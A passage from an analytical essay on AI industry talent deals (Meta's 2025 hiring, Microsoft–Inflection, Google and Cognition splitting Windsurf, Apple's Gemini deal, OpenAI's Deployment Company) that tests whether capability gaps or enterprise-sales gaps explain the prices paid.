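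Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, and he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he is a better witness to Zuckerberg's reaction than to how the team produced the scores.

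But other reports support his account of what followed. Zuckerberg admitted in April 2025 that Meta had fallen behind, according to Gizmodo's *How Google Killed OpenAI’s $3 Billion Deal Without an Acquisition*. According to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*, Bloomberg linked the trouble with Llama 4 and Behemoth to Zuckerberg's plan to recruit about 50 people for a new group. Meta had also been losing staff. Boris Cherny, for example, left in 2024 for Anthropic, where he created its coding product, Claude Code.

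At the end of June 2025, Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that Meta would begin work on new models meant to reach the frontier within about a year. The memo, which Fortune published in full, names 11 technical recruits and lists what each had built. Eight had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google, and the other three on image generation, speech and running models efficiently. Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI. A memo like this is meant to impress, but the recruits' records closely match Meta's most obvious gap.

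Alexandr Wang, one of Meta's most expensive hires, fits this explanation less well. His arrival cost Meta about $14 billion, but he had not led the training of a frontier model, and LeCun called him inexperienced in research. Wang may have known a good deal about how rivals worked, since Zuckerberg credited his company, Scale AI, in a memo with a part in developing almost all the leading models. Kwok notes on Kwokchain that many of the recruits resembled founders more than researchers. He thinks Zuckerberg wanted people who could build the working AI lab he felt Meta lacked, which would mean the gap was partly in leadership.

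The other is Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple. *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025) reports that his team's models were weak enough that Apple was considering replacing them in Siri, its voice assistant, with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A reported $200 million is a surprising price for the head of that team if companies pay for people who have already built what they lack. Meta may have blamed the weak models on Apple's management and budget rather than on Pang, who had worked at Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2021.

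### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

When Microsoft hired Inflection's team in March 2024, its customers could already use some of the best models in the world. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products, as the CMA describes. But Microsoft lacked a leading model of its own, and OpenAI's leadership crisis four months earlier had shown how risky that was.

Inflection's staff had trained a model that did fairly well against OpenAI's on standard tests, and the CMA judged their chatbot broadly comparable to many of its competitors in general intelligence and accuracy.

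But Microsoft could not simply set them to work on a rival to OpenAI's models. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. The contract also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Microsoft developed smaller language models and systems for images and voice in the meantime. While those limits lasted, Microsoft could not have closed its gap in frontier models by hiring researchers.

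Mustafa Suleyman's first job at Microsoft was to run consumer products such as Copilot. The CMA concluded that the deal let his team continue Inflection's consumer AI plans at Microsoft. The deal looks more like an attempt to improve products than to build a frontier model. The published decision omits Microsoft's own account of its strategy and some other motives that the CMA found in internal documents.

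A new agreement in 2025 freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman then set up a superintelligence team and said "Microsoft needs to be self-sufficient in AI", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*. He told Axios he was looking for people with more fundamental research skills, which suggests the Inflection team was not enough for the new task.

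Microsoft's 2024 deal brought in people who had trained large models, perhaps as insurance in case its partnership with OpenAI failed or the contract changed. At about $650 million plus the recruits' pay, this insurance would have been cheap beside the billions Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Microsoft's gap was mainly its dependence on OpenAI, since the models it could offer customers were already excellent.

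### Amazon and agents

Amazon's deal with Adept in June 2024 is harder to judge. Amazon's own models were not among the leaders, but like Microsoft, it had invested in a company with leading models, which in Amazon's case was Anthropic. Adept worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Amazon hired its chief executive and other key staff and licensed its systems and datasets, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. The chief executive, David Luan, went on to lead an Amazon laboratory that worked on agents, so Amazon used the recruits' expertise.

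But it is not clear that Amazon was behind its rivals in agents. In September 2024 the CMA wrote that some developers had only begun building agents, and that neither it nor the companies it consulted had found objective criteria for judging them. Amazon may have been trying to enter a new field early rather than catch up in an established one.

### Google's models and Windsurf's products

Google had no obvious gap in models when it paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to hire the chief executive and other leading staff of Windsurf, a coding startup, and obtain a licence. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been first on LMArena three months earlier. Gemini had also scored more than three times as high as Maverick on the long-story test.

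Kwok argues on Kwokchain that Google had superior models but had not shown that it could repeatedly turn them into products customers wanted. Windsurf's team had done this. Google left behind a business with more than $80 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate). Kwok infers that Google thought it could rebuild the product and customer base more easily than it could develop such a team. Google assigned the recruits to work on coding agents at Google DeepMind, which fits his reading.

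Kwok infers Google's motive from the form of the deal and gives no figures for how many people used Google's existing coding tools. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but that deal collapsed before Google stepped in. Google might have made the same deal if it mainly wanted to keep the team from OpenAI.

If Kwok is right, the value of these recruits depended on how many more people would use and pay for Google's models, and had little to do with making its training runs more efficient. That number is harder to estimate in advance than a saving on compute. A company that tops the model rankings would also still have reason to pay heavily for a team whose strength is in products.

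### OpenAI paid heavily too

A company can pay extreme sums without a capability gap of its own. OpenAI was not behind in the way Meta was. It had popularised the chatbot with ChatGPT, and several of the researchers Meta hired had built OpenAI's reasoning models. Yet OpenAI's share-based pay reached $4.4 billion in 2024, and the company matched or countered some of Meta's offers in 2025.

One reply is that companies with leading AI pay so much because rivals that are behind try to hire their researchers. This explains much of what happened in the summer of 2025. Less than two weeks after Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI executives wrote in an internal memo that it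 felt as though "someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The executives then began to reconsider pay.

In the earlier example, the leader would lose $10 million a year if the researcher retired. But if the researcher's new employer would catch up and take another $50 million a year of the leader's business, keeping the researcher is worth $60 million a year. The laggard's gap therefore raises pay at both companies, because the leader may match the offer even though it already has nine others with the same knowledge.

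This reply is weaker for 2024, when OpenAI's share-based pay was already rising steeply. Other companies were competing for its staff by then, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much their bids contributed to the increase.

A gap explains hiring much more convincingly when the weakness was visible before the hiring began, as with Meta's missing reasoning models. OpenAI's deals could also be explained by gaps, but in products. It tried to buy Windsurf, and it had no device of its own when it paid $6.5 billion, according to Kwokchain, for io, the device startup of former Apple designer Jony Ive. But every company lacks something, and even OpenAI trailed Google on LMArena in April 2025. If any missing product counts as a gap, almost any hire can be explained this way afterwards.

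### Apple was behind and did not join the bidding

By mid-2025 Apple's difficulties were at least as obvious as Meta's. Customers had responded poorly to Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and Apple had repeatedly delayed a new Siri. Gurman reported that Apple had taken Siri away from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, and that talk of using outside models was hurting morale in Pang's team of about 100.

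Being behind in AI does not by itself lead a company to bid for researchers, since Apple was behind and lost them instead. It apparently did not try to match Meta's offer to Pang, according to MacRumors (2025). Two of his close colleagues, Tom Gunter and Mark Lee, also joined Meta in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta is luring more top AI researchers from Apple with million-dollar deals* (2025). At least four more AI researchers and a senior Siri executive had left by the end of January 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026).

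Apple did make some deals for AI startups, but not to acquire a team that could train frontier models:

- It bought the Israeli startup Q.ai for close to $2 billion, a Financial Times figure cited in MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year* (2026). Q.ai analyses facial expressions to detect silent speech.
- It used a small licensing-and-hire deal for Animato, a maker of virtual avatars. Apple could hire certain employees, and it received a non-exclusive licence and the startup's patent applications, according to MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* (2026).
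- In October 2026 an EU website disclosed its acquihire of Huxe, an audio app founded by three people who had worked on Google's NotebookLM. It was at least Apple's fourth AI deal disclosed that year, Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, reports.

Apple paid about three times as much for Q.ai as Microsoft paid Inflection. So Apple had the cash for a large deal, and the Animato deal shows it was willing to use the licensing structure.

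Apple turned to a rival, Google, for its main models. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis of Apple's next generation of models. According to their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation". The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) put the planned price at about $1 billion a year.

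That sum would pay for only 20 researchers at $50 million a year each, and Apple would still have needed to buy their chips. Meta's investment in Scale AI alone would cover the reported fee for 14 years. By April 2026, Meta's spending had produced a new model, Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) thought might make the company competitive again. Apple got access to a leading model more cheaply but became dependent on a competitor, much as Microsoft had with OpenAI.

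Defenders of the capability-gap explanation can answer that a company needs money and determination, as well as a gap, to make large offers. This is reasonable, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that Apple lacked determination is that it did not make large offers.

Capital spending is a more independent measure. Apple spent $12.72 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). Meta spent more than five times as much in 2025. If both companies devoted the same share of their capital spending to compute for AI research, a recruit who made that compute 1% more productive would be worth less than a fifth as much to Apple as to Meta. Apple's reluctance to match Meta's pay was therefore consistent with its smaller investment in AI.

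It is still unclear why Apple chose to invest so much less. Apple could wait because people kept buying its phones, but Meta could have waited too, since its main business was also thriving. The immediate threat to sales therefore doesn't explain why the two companies responded so differently to falling behind.

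## Gaps in enterprise sales as the explanation

A company with an excellent AI model still has to persuade large organisations to buy it. Some technology firms may pay for a startup's team because they are bad at enterprise sales themselves. Alternatively, some founders may join a large company because their startup is bad at enterprise sales. These explanations lead to different expectations about who moves and who stays.

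### When the buyer has the gap

The newsletter Innovest argues that fast-growing AI companies take teams from startups partly to compete for large organisations as customers, among whom their own reach is limited. This argument has become stronger as the leading models have become more alike. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that it is now harder to win customers on model performance alone, and that organisations need to know how to use the tools.

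Selling to a large organisation takes a lot of work besides the sale. Jeff Wang, who ran the coding startup Windsurf after its founders left, described some of it in an interview that Bush (2026) summarises in *Jeff Wang on Windsurf and the Cognition Acquisition*. Customers need help with access controls, security reviews and training. Many of their employees never use the product well because they don't know where to start. Customers want faster or cheaper engineering, so a supplier that delivers only a licence may not keep the contract.

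An established supplier can skip some of these steps. Sacra's *Copilot Bundling Beats Cursor* gives the example of GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and managing code. An organisation that already uses GitHub's enterprise service can add its Copilot coding assistant, for $19 or $39 per user per month, through the same billing and administration system. A newer supplier must first get approval from the organisation's security, procurement and legal departments, and could lose the sale even with a better product. Hiring a team that knows how to get these approvals might save it years.

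### When the startup has the gap

Dempsey gives the fullest account of the startups' side in *Bitter Lessons From HALO'd Companies*, arguing that Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf were all in the wrong position soon after investors backed them. Many founders of such companies used their reputations to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at high valuations before they had a product that enough people wanted, then discovered that competing with the leading model companies would take far more money than they had expected.

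A high valuation makes it harder for a startup to change course. Kwok points out on Kwokchain that investors may value a startup for its team in one round and for its revenue in the next. If the revenue doesn't arrive, the founders may not be able to raise more money on acceptable terms. A large company can then offer them plenty of computing power and a huge number of existing customers.

Dempsey writes with hindsight and from outside these companies, and he acknowledges that he may be missing details. His argument is also broader than enterprise sales, covering money, compute, brand and distribution (the ability to get a product to customers of any kind).

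Gaps in enterprise sales also explain why founders sell better than they explain why buyers pay so much. Suppose a startup would be worth $1 billion as an independent company, and its team is worth $2 billion to a buyer. The two sides could agree on any price in between. If poor sales reduce the startup's independent value to $300 million, its founders will be keener to sell, but they will have less reason to hold out for a high price. An explanation for a price in the billions still has to show why the team is worth that much to the buyer.

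### Who should move, and who should stay

A buyer with a gap in enterprise sales should want the startup's customers and the staff who sell, market and deploy its product. Customers' contracts are normally with the company rather than with individual salespeople, so the buyer would usually have to purchase the whole business to get them. The buyer could still go ahead if some of the researchers left.

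If a gap in the startup's enterprise sales explains the deal, its founders and researchers would be expected to move to a company with more money and customers, leaving a weak business behind. But a scarcity of expert researchers or a gap in the buyer's AI capability would produce the same pattern. The startup's sales performance before the deal is the best evidence for telling these explanations apart.

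Windsurf is an unusually good test because, within four days, one company took its founders and researchers and another took its sales team and customers.

### How Windsurf built its sales team

Former MIT classmates Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded Windsurf in 2021. They called it Codeium until April 2025 (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). Its main product was a code editor with an AI assistant that could explain code, write it and check it for bugs.

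At first, Windsurf gave developers free tools that suggested code as they typed. Wang told Bush that some of these developers later recommended the product to their employers, which made it easier to start serious sales conversations. The company also earned early revenue by installing its software on customers' own computers, a service fewer competitors offered.

Windsurf then expanded its go-to-market team from 3 people in February 2024 to 75 in April 2025, according to Sacra's *Windsurf Top-Down Enterprise Wedge*. Cursor, a more popular coding tool, had only seven sales representatives by then. By July 2025 Windsurf had more than 350 enterprise customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Enterprise customers paid an average of less than about $234,000 a year, since the revenue also included individual subscriptions.

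### OpenAI's $3 billion offer

OpenAI first approached Cursor's maker, Anysphere, which was not interested in a sale. In May 2025, OpenAI then entered an exclusive agreement with Windsurf to buy the whole company for $3 billion.

OpenAI may have wanted Windsurf more for its editor and data than for the customers it would have gained. Sacra's *Why OpenAI wants Windsurf* emphasises the editor, which OpenAI could have bundled with ChatGPT subscriptions costing $20 or $200 a month. Windsurf also handled more than 100 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, in code edits every day, and OpenAI could have used this data to train its models. The subscriptions in Sacra's example are for individuals, so this account has little to do with selling to large organisations.

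News of the offer immediately caused trouble for Windsurf. Some of its features ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic cut Windsurf's access when Windsurf appeared set to become part of a competitor. Wang later told Axios that Anthropic "looked at us differently" because it thought Windsurf was with OpenAI.

Microsoft was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required OpenAI to share its technology, and two people familiar with the talks told The Information that Windsurf's team was worried about how its product would fit into that arrangement. Microsoft owned GitHub Copilot, a direct competitor to Windsurf. Innovest gives another possible reason, that Windsurf was pressing OpenAI for more investment, but says the exact cause is unknown. OpenAI confirmed to Garfinkle in July that the exclusivity period had expired and that Windsurf was free to look elsewhere.

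### Google hires the founders

On 11 July 2025, Google announced it was hiring Mohan, Chen and a small group of their colleagues to work on coding agents at Google DeepMind. Press reports put the total at roughly 40 people. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) cites people familiar with the deal for the $2.4 billion price, while SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) gives $2.3 billion. Google declined to comment on the price but said it was not taking a stake in Windsurf. Google's licence was non-exclusive, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

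The price comes to about $60 million per person hired, but the hires did not receive all of it. Investors also did well from the deal, according to early reports discussed in *Windsurf’s Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* (Dotan and Newcomer, 2025).

Google left behind most of Windsurf's 250 employees, including the sales team, and all of its customers. A senior Silicon Valley lawyer told Dotan and Newcomer that deals like this let a buyer get a team's know-how without a company's "legacy", such as incompatible or inferior technology. Google's choice fits well with Kwok's view that it wanted people who could turn its models into popular coding products. If Google had wanted a better way to reach large organisations, leaving behind 75 people who specialised in doing so would have been strange.

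Wang, until then Windsurf's head of business, became its interim chief executive. He told Axios that people at the company were crying (*Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes*, 2025). Over the weekend, employees approached at least two other AI startups about a sale, but the chief executives of both declined to discuss it.

### Cognition buys the rest

On Monday 14 July, the coding startup Cognition announced that it would buy what remained of Windsurf. Verdict reports that the purchase covered Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand and business, along with its engineering, product and go-to-market teams. Every employee was to benefit financially, and Windsurf let their shares vest sooner than planned.

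According to Sacra, annual recurring revenue from Cognition's programming agent, Devin, grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025, mainly because individual developers and small teams signed up on their own. Wang told his staff in *The Next Chapter* that some of the world's largest companies already used Devin. But Cognition lacked the kind of sales organisation that Windsurf had built.

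Axios reported that Cognition was looking to fill this gap. "Not only did the products not overlap, but the teams didn't really overlap," Wang said. He had good reason to describe the merger this way, since he had just negotiated it and needed to reassure customers, but the revenue figures and the growth of Windsurf's sales team support him.

Cognition's next moves are less clear evidence. Within three weeks it had cut 30 Windsurf employees and offered nine months' salary to any of the remaining 200 or so who would leave, according to The Information. This seems odd if Cognition valued the sales team it had just bought. Cognition said it expected people to work six days and 80 hours a week, and wanted only those who accepted that. Nobody has published how many salespeople took the offer.

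GTMBA's *Why I'm Staying at Cognition* describes the new job of a Windsurf salesperson who stayed. The team had to develop a new way of selling Devin, which was harder to explain than Windsurf but brought in much larger contracts. The team could start with Windsurf's existing customers. The salesperson says that all the top sellers stayed, but may be biased as a current employee.

Cognition reported in September 2025 that buying Windsurf had more than doubled its annual recurring revenue. Goldman Sachs, Citi and Dell were among the large organisations using the combined platform, according to VentureBeat (2025). A year later, Cognition's yearly revenue rate was close to $900 million and investors valued it at $48 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*. Demand for AI coding tools was rising quickly anyway, so it is impossible to say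 how much of this growth came from Windsurf's salespeople.

Cognition kept Windsurf's sales leadership longer than its brand. In 2026 it renamed the Windsurf editor Devin Desktop, and by then Wang was Cognition's "President, New Enterprise", according to Messina's *RIP Windsurf*. This suggests that Windsurf's skill at selling to large organisations mattered to Cognition at least as much as the Windsurf name.

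### Comparing the prices

Cognition did not disclose what it paid. VentureBeat gives an unsourced estimate of $250 million, and xagi-labs' *3x in 3 months*, a reposted newsletter, puts the price at $300 million. The true figure could lie outside this range, but Innovest describes the price as a small fraction of what OpenAI would have paid.

| Buyer | What it would get | Price | Price divided by yearly revenue |
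|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (offer lapsed) | The whole company | $3 billion | 37 |
| Google | About 40 people and a non-exclusive licence | $2.4 billion | No revenue included |
| Cognition | The technology, product, customers and remaining staff | $250 million to $300 million (estimates) | 3 to 4 |

Google and Cognition together paid about $2.7 billion, roughly nine-tenths of OpenAI's offer. Google paid about nine-tenths of the $2.7 billion, which might suggest that the founders and researchers accounted for nearly all of Windsurf's value and the sales business for very little.

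However, neither price was for talent or sales alone. Google paid for a licence as well as people. Cognition bought the technology that Google had licensed, along with a finished product, and took on engineers. Neither company has published a breakdown of its price.

The circumstances were also very different. Google was bidding for a team that OpenAI had recently been willing to pay billions for, while Cognition was bidding for a company that had lost its founders on Friday and might soon lose customers. At least two other potential buyers had refused to talk. Wang described Windsurf's options as "excellent" in his note to staff, but judging by the price, its bargaining position was weak.

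Cognition may have got a bargain because Windsurf had to sell in a hurry. Investors had valued Cognition at $4 billion earlier in 2025, about 55 times its yearly revenue in June. At the same multiple, Windsurf, with $82 million in revenue, would have been worth around $4.5 billion, more than OpenAI offered for the entire company. A price of three or four times revenue looks very low by comparison, even though 55 times would be far too high for a business without its founders.

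Windsurf's revenue was also less valuable than it looked. Sacra describes its gross margins as "materially negative", meaning the product cost more to run than customers paid. Most of that cost came from using frontier models. If Windsurf spent $1.30 running the product for every dollar of revenue, it would lose about $25 million a year on revenue of $82 million, before paying for its offices or sales team. If its sellers doubled revenue at the same margin, the loss would grow to about $49 million.

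### Did Windsurf have a sales problem?

Dempsey counts Windsurf among the startups that accepted a deal because they were losing. He argues that it had failed to match Cursor's brand or distribution, and that the large model companies were about to push it further behind with their own coding products. He thinks the best it could hope for was second place, or perhaps fourth or fifth if those companies succeeded.

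This is hard to reconcile with a lack of enterprise sales. Windsurf had more than ten times as many go-to-market staff as Cursor had sales representatives, and Wang wrote that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter. The staffing comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because go-to-market staff include marketing and deployment workers. Even so, Windsurf seems to have been ahead of Cursor in selling to managers, while Cursor was ahead in attracting developers. Investors had recently valued Cursor's maker at $9 billion, about three times OpenAI's offer for Windsurf.

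Dempsey's argument about money is more convincing. He says Windsurf was doing well but probably could not have raised enough capital to compete for another five years. Negative margins and the cost of its research team would have made the shortfall worse. Wang told Axios that the research effort had required heavy spending on staff and computing infrastructure. After the researchers left for Google, the company could use whichever outside model offered the best value.

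Google could easily pay for that research and had its own models, so Mohan and Chen may have moved because they needed Google's money and models, even though they had plenty of customers. In their statement, they said only that they were excited to join.

### Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI

The enterprise-sales explanation fits the other large deals less well. Inflection and Character.AI offered chatbots mainly to consumers, so they had no large enterprise sales teams for Microsoft or Google to acquire. Microsoft put the people it hired from Inflection in a consumer AI division, and the remaining company turned to business customers.

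Both startups do fit Dempsey's broader account. Inflection had a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, which seemed enormous in 2023, but he says it soon proved too small. Meanwhile, ChatGPT became the default chatbot. Inflection was short of users, money and chips, and a better enterprise sales team would not have solved all of these problems.

Dempsey thinks Character.AI's founder, Noam Shazeer, originally saw its role-playing chatbot as a way to collect training data and perhaps to pay for compute. This plan became less promising when Meta released capable Llama models for anyone to use. Someone mainly interested in building very advanced AI would then have had good reason to return to Google. But this is Dempsey's inference about Shazeer's thinking, and a $2.7 billion payment would have attracted even a founder whose plan was going well.

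Scale AI had valuable business customers, but Meta's investment drove some of them away. According to Innovest, OpenAI and Google ended their contracts with Scale after the deal, and Scale laid off 14% of its remaining workforce. Scale prepared training data for Meta's competitors, which had obvious reasons to leave once Meta owned nearly half of the company.

Meta must have expected at least some of these losses, so it is very unlikely to have paid about $14 billion to get Scale's customers. Scale did not fit the startup version of the explanation either. Dempsey excludes it from his argument because it had built a valuable business and sold at what many investors would have considered a good price.

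Scale's experience may also help to explain why Google did not buy Windsurf's business. A startup that works with several competing AI companies can lose the others as customers or suppliers as soon as one of them buys it. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude merely because OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. Google also competed with Anthropic, so it might have faced the same problem if it had bought the whole company. Windsurf regained full access to Claude under Cognition, which did not sell a rival general-purpose model.

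### Buyers with sales forces of their own

Microsoft, Google and Amazon had sold cloud computing to large organisations for years before these deals, so they already had sales staff, as well as contracts and procurement approvals at many potential AI customers. They may still have been bad at selling AI, since a salesperson who knows databases may struggle to explain what an agent can do, but the startups they chose had little to teach them about selling it. Windsurf was the clearest exception, and Google did not take its sales team.

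In 2026 Google committed $750 million to finance AI projects carried out by partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and KPMG, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just acquired the consulting firm it was born alongside* (2026). That is less than a third of what Google reportedly paid in the Windsurf deal, and it pays for help from consulting firms that already have relationships with many large organisations.

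The buyer's version of the explanation fits Meta less well. Meta made its money from advertising rather than from selling software or cloud computing to large organisations, so its enterprise-sales gap was probably wider than Google's or Microsoft's. Yet in the summer of 2025 it spent its largest sums on researchers and technical leaders. The gap may not have mattered much to Meta, because it could use better AI in its own apps and advertising.

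### Cursor and Koala

Smaller deals provide better evidence that AI companies buy startups to improve their enterprise sales. In 2025 Cursor's maker acquired Koala, a startup whose software helped salespeople decide which potential customers to contact and what to say to them.

Cursor was already popular in large organisations, and Koala wrote when it announced the deal that 64% of Fortune 500 companies used it. But developers can start using a product long before their employer approves it for everyone. To win that approval, Cursor needed detailed permissions, records of who had done what, and other features that security departments expect. It also needed people who could talk to technology chiefs and procurement staff.

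One of Koala's founders had helped Dropbox turn a popular self-service product into one that large organisations would buy, and all three had worked on enterprise features at the data company Segment. In their announcement, they listed enterprise readiness and go-to-market strategy among their new responsibilities, and said the recent investments would speed up work that might otherwise take several years. Cursor had also bought Resourcely, which helped companies avoid mistakes when setting up their computing infrastructure.

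This is close to what the buyer's version predicts, except that Cursor did not keep Koala's customers. Koala's *So Long, and Thanks for All the Eucalyptus* (2025) told them that the product would close on 30 September and recommended a competitor, Common Room. These customers used Koala to improve their own sales, so unlike Windsurf's customers, they were not buyers of coding tools. Cursor wanted the founders' experience of selling to large organisations, and perhaps some of Koala's code, which the founders said the deal would preserve.

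Koala's founders also had their own reasons to leave. They wrote that AI had changed what their customers needed and that they no longer believed Koala was the best company to provide it. They had also come to enjoy building with Cursor more than building their own product. So Cursor's lack of enterprise experience and the founders' doubts about Koala could both have led to the deal.

### Anthropic and Humanloop

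In August 2025 Anthropic hired most of the team from Humanloop, a startup that helped organisations test, compare and manage AI models. All three co-founders joined, along with several engineers and researchers (Bowden, 2025, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*). Humanloop's customers included healthcare providers and financial firms, which tend to be cautious about new software.

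The timing suggests that Anthropic was trying hard to win large customers. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reports that a week earlier OpenAI had offered its enterprise product to US federal executive agencies for $1 a year, and that Anthropic responded by offering the same price to all three branches of government.

But Humanloop's staff were experts in testing and deployment rather than sales, and Anthropic emphasised their value for AI safety and tools. The deal helped Anthropic to serve large organisations, but it could also be seen as filling a gap in its products. Sales gaps and product gaps are hard to separate here, since better tools for testing a model make it easier to sell to a bank.

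The form of the deal is also unclear. Anthropic told City AM that it had not bought the company or its intellectual property, but Humanloop (2025) told customers that its platform would close "following our acquisition". Humanloop may have used "acquisition" loosely. Anthropic did not take over the platform, which closed on 8 September. Customers had to export their data before then.

### OpenAI's Deployment Company

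OpenAI invested much more in helping organisations use AI. On 11 May 2026 it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and mostly owns, with more than $4 billion from outside investors. The investment firm TPG led the group, which includes private equity firms and consultancies.

The new company employs forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation. Palantir, a data company with many military and intelligence customers, popularised this approach because its software needed so much customisation. In a typical project, according to OpenAI (2026), the engineers first look for the places where AI could be most useful, then agree with the customer on a few processes to change. They build and test a system for each process, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data and security controls, and then put it into everyday use.

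OpenAI already had more than a million business customers, but it had trouble getting them to use AI in important work. Customers that never get beyond a small trial are unlikely to spend much. The Next Web reports that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but only about a third had extended it across the whole organisation.

To get experienced staff quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a British consultancy founded in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI. Tomoro had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. It built a customer support agent in 12 weeks for Supercell, a games company with 110 million users. According to The Next Web, the agent cut the cost of handling a support request by 90%.

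In July 2026 the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios reported that the deal would bring its total to hundreds of deployment engineers. Trouble finding customers doesn't seem to explain why the acquired firms sold. Tomoro had increased its monthly revenue tenfold in a year and quadrupled its staff.

These two purchases are the strongest evidence for the buyer's version, because OpenAI said openly that it wanted people who could help large organisations use its models. But they are not evidence that such people cost anything like $60 million each. OpenAI disclosed neither price, and even if the Deployment Company had spent $4 billion on Tomoro alone, that would have been about $27 million per employee. The $4 billion also had to pay for Northslope, later acquisitions and the company's operations.

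Still, OpenAI was willing to pay a lot for the effort as a whole. According to The Next Web, it guaranteed its private equity backers a return of 17.5% a year for five years, which would turn each $1 billion invested into about $2.2 billion if the return compounds. OpenAI accepted these terms because it expected deployment to become a much larger business, or because it wanted access to the more than 2,000 companies that its investment and consulting partners sponsor.

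OpenAI's rivals saw the same opportunity. Anthropic set up a $1.5 billion joint venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to deploy its models, and Google paid its consulting partners to do similar work. Several leading AI companies therefore had an enterprise-sales gap by 2026, but they filled it through joint ventures, partnerships and purchases of whole companies rather than nine-figure offers to individuals.

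### Do buyers who want sales staff buy the whole company?

They usually do in the cases above, although there are too few of them to establish a rule.

| Buyer and startup | Expertise the buyer appears to have wanted | Did it buy the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and Windsurf | Enterprise sales, as well as a product and engineers | Yes, after the founders had left |
| Cursor's maker and Koala | Preparing a product for large organisations | Yes, according to Koala |
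| Anthropic and Humanloop | Testing and deploying AI in organisations | No, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Tomoro | Deployment inside client organisations | Agreed to |
| OpenAI and Northslope | Deployment inside client organisations | Agreed to |

Humanloop is the clear exception. Koala announced that Cursor had acquired the company. Innovest reports that Cursor took only Koala's top engineers, which could make Koala another exception, but Koala's own announcement is the better source.

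One practical reason for the pattern is that most of what a new employer wants from a researcher is in the researcher's head, while a sales team is much less useful without its contracts, customer records and a product it knows how to sell. Similarly, 150 engineers halfway through projects for large clients can't easily abandon that work and start again at OpenAI, but buying their company lets the work continue.

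The size of the buyer could produce a similar pattern. Cognition and Cursor's maker were startups, and had less reason than Google or Microsoft to fear a long merger review. OpenAI's purchases are more informative because it was large enough to attract regulators' attention. It still agreed to buy Tomoro and Northslope outright, subject to the usual approvals, and was willing to wait months to complete the first deal. Perhaps it needed the client contracts, or expected regulators to raise few objections to the purchase of a small consultancy.

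But buying a whole company doesn't show that the buyer wanted its salespeople. OpenAI tried to buy all of Windsurf, though it seems to have mainly wanted the product, its users and their data. Companies also buy whole startups for their technology or brand.

A company with an enterprise-sales gap can also fill it through ordinary hiring. Windsurf apparently did this when it added 72 people to its go-to-market team in 14 months. If each of the team's 75 people cost $400,000 a year, including commission, the team would cost $30 million a year, and the $2.4 billion that Google reportedly paid would fund it for 80 years. A company in a hurry might pay extra for a team that already works well together, but paying billions would be hard to justify when it could build its own in little more than a year.

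## Executive ambition and rivalry as the explanation

Apple and Meta were both behind in AI in 2025, but only Meta offered researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. The two companies had different leaders, so the largest offers may reflect what a chief executive wants more than what a researcher adds. Hiring a researcher to keep them from a competitor should be considered separately, because it can make business sense even for an executive with no personal ambition.

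### Zuckerberg's recruiting campaign

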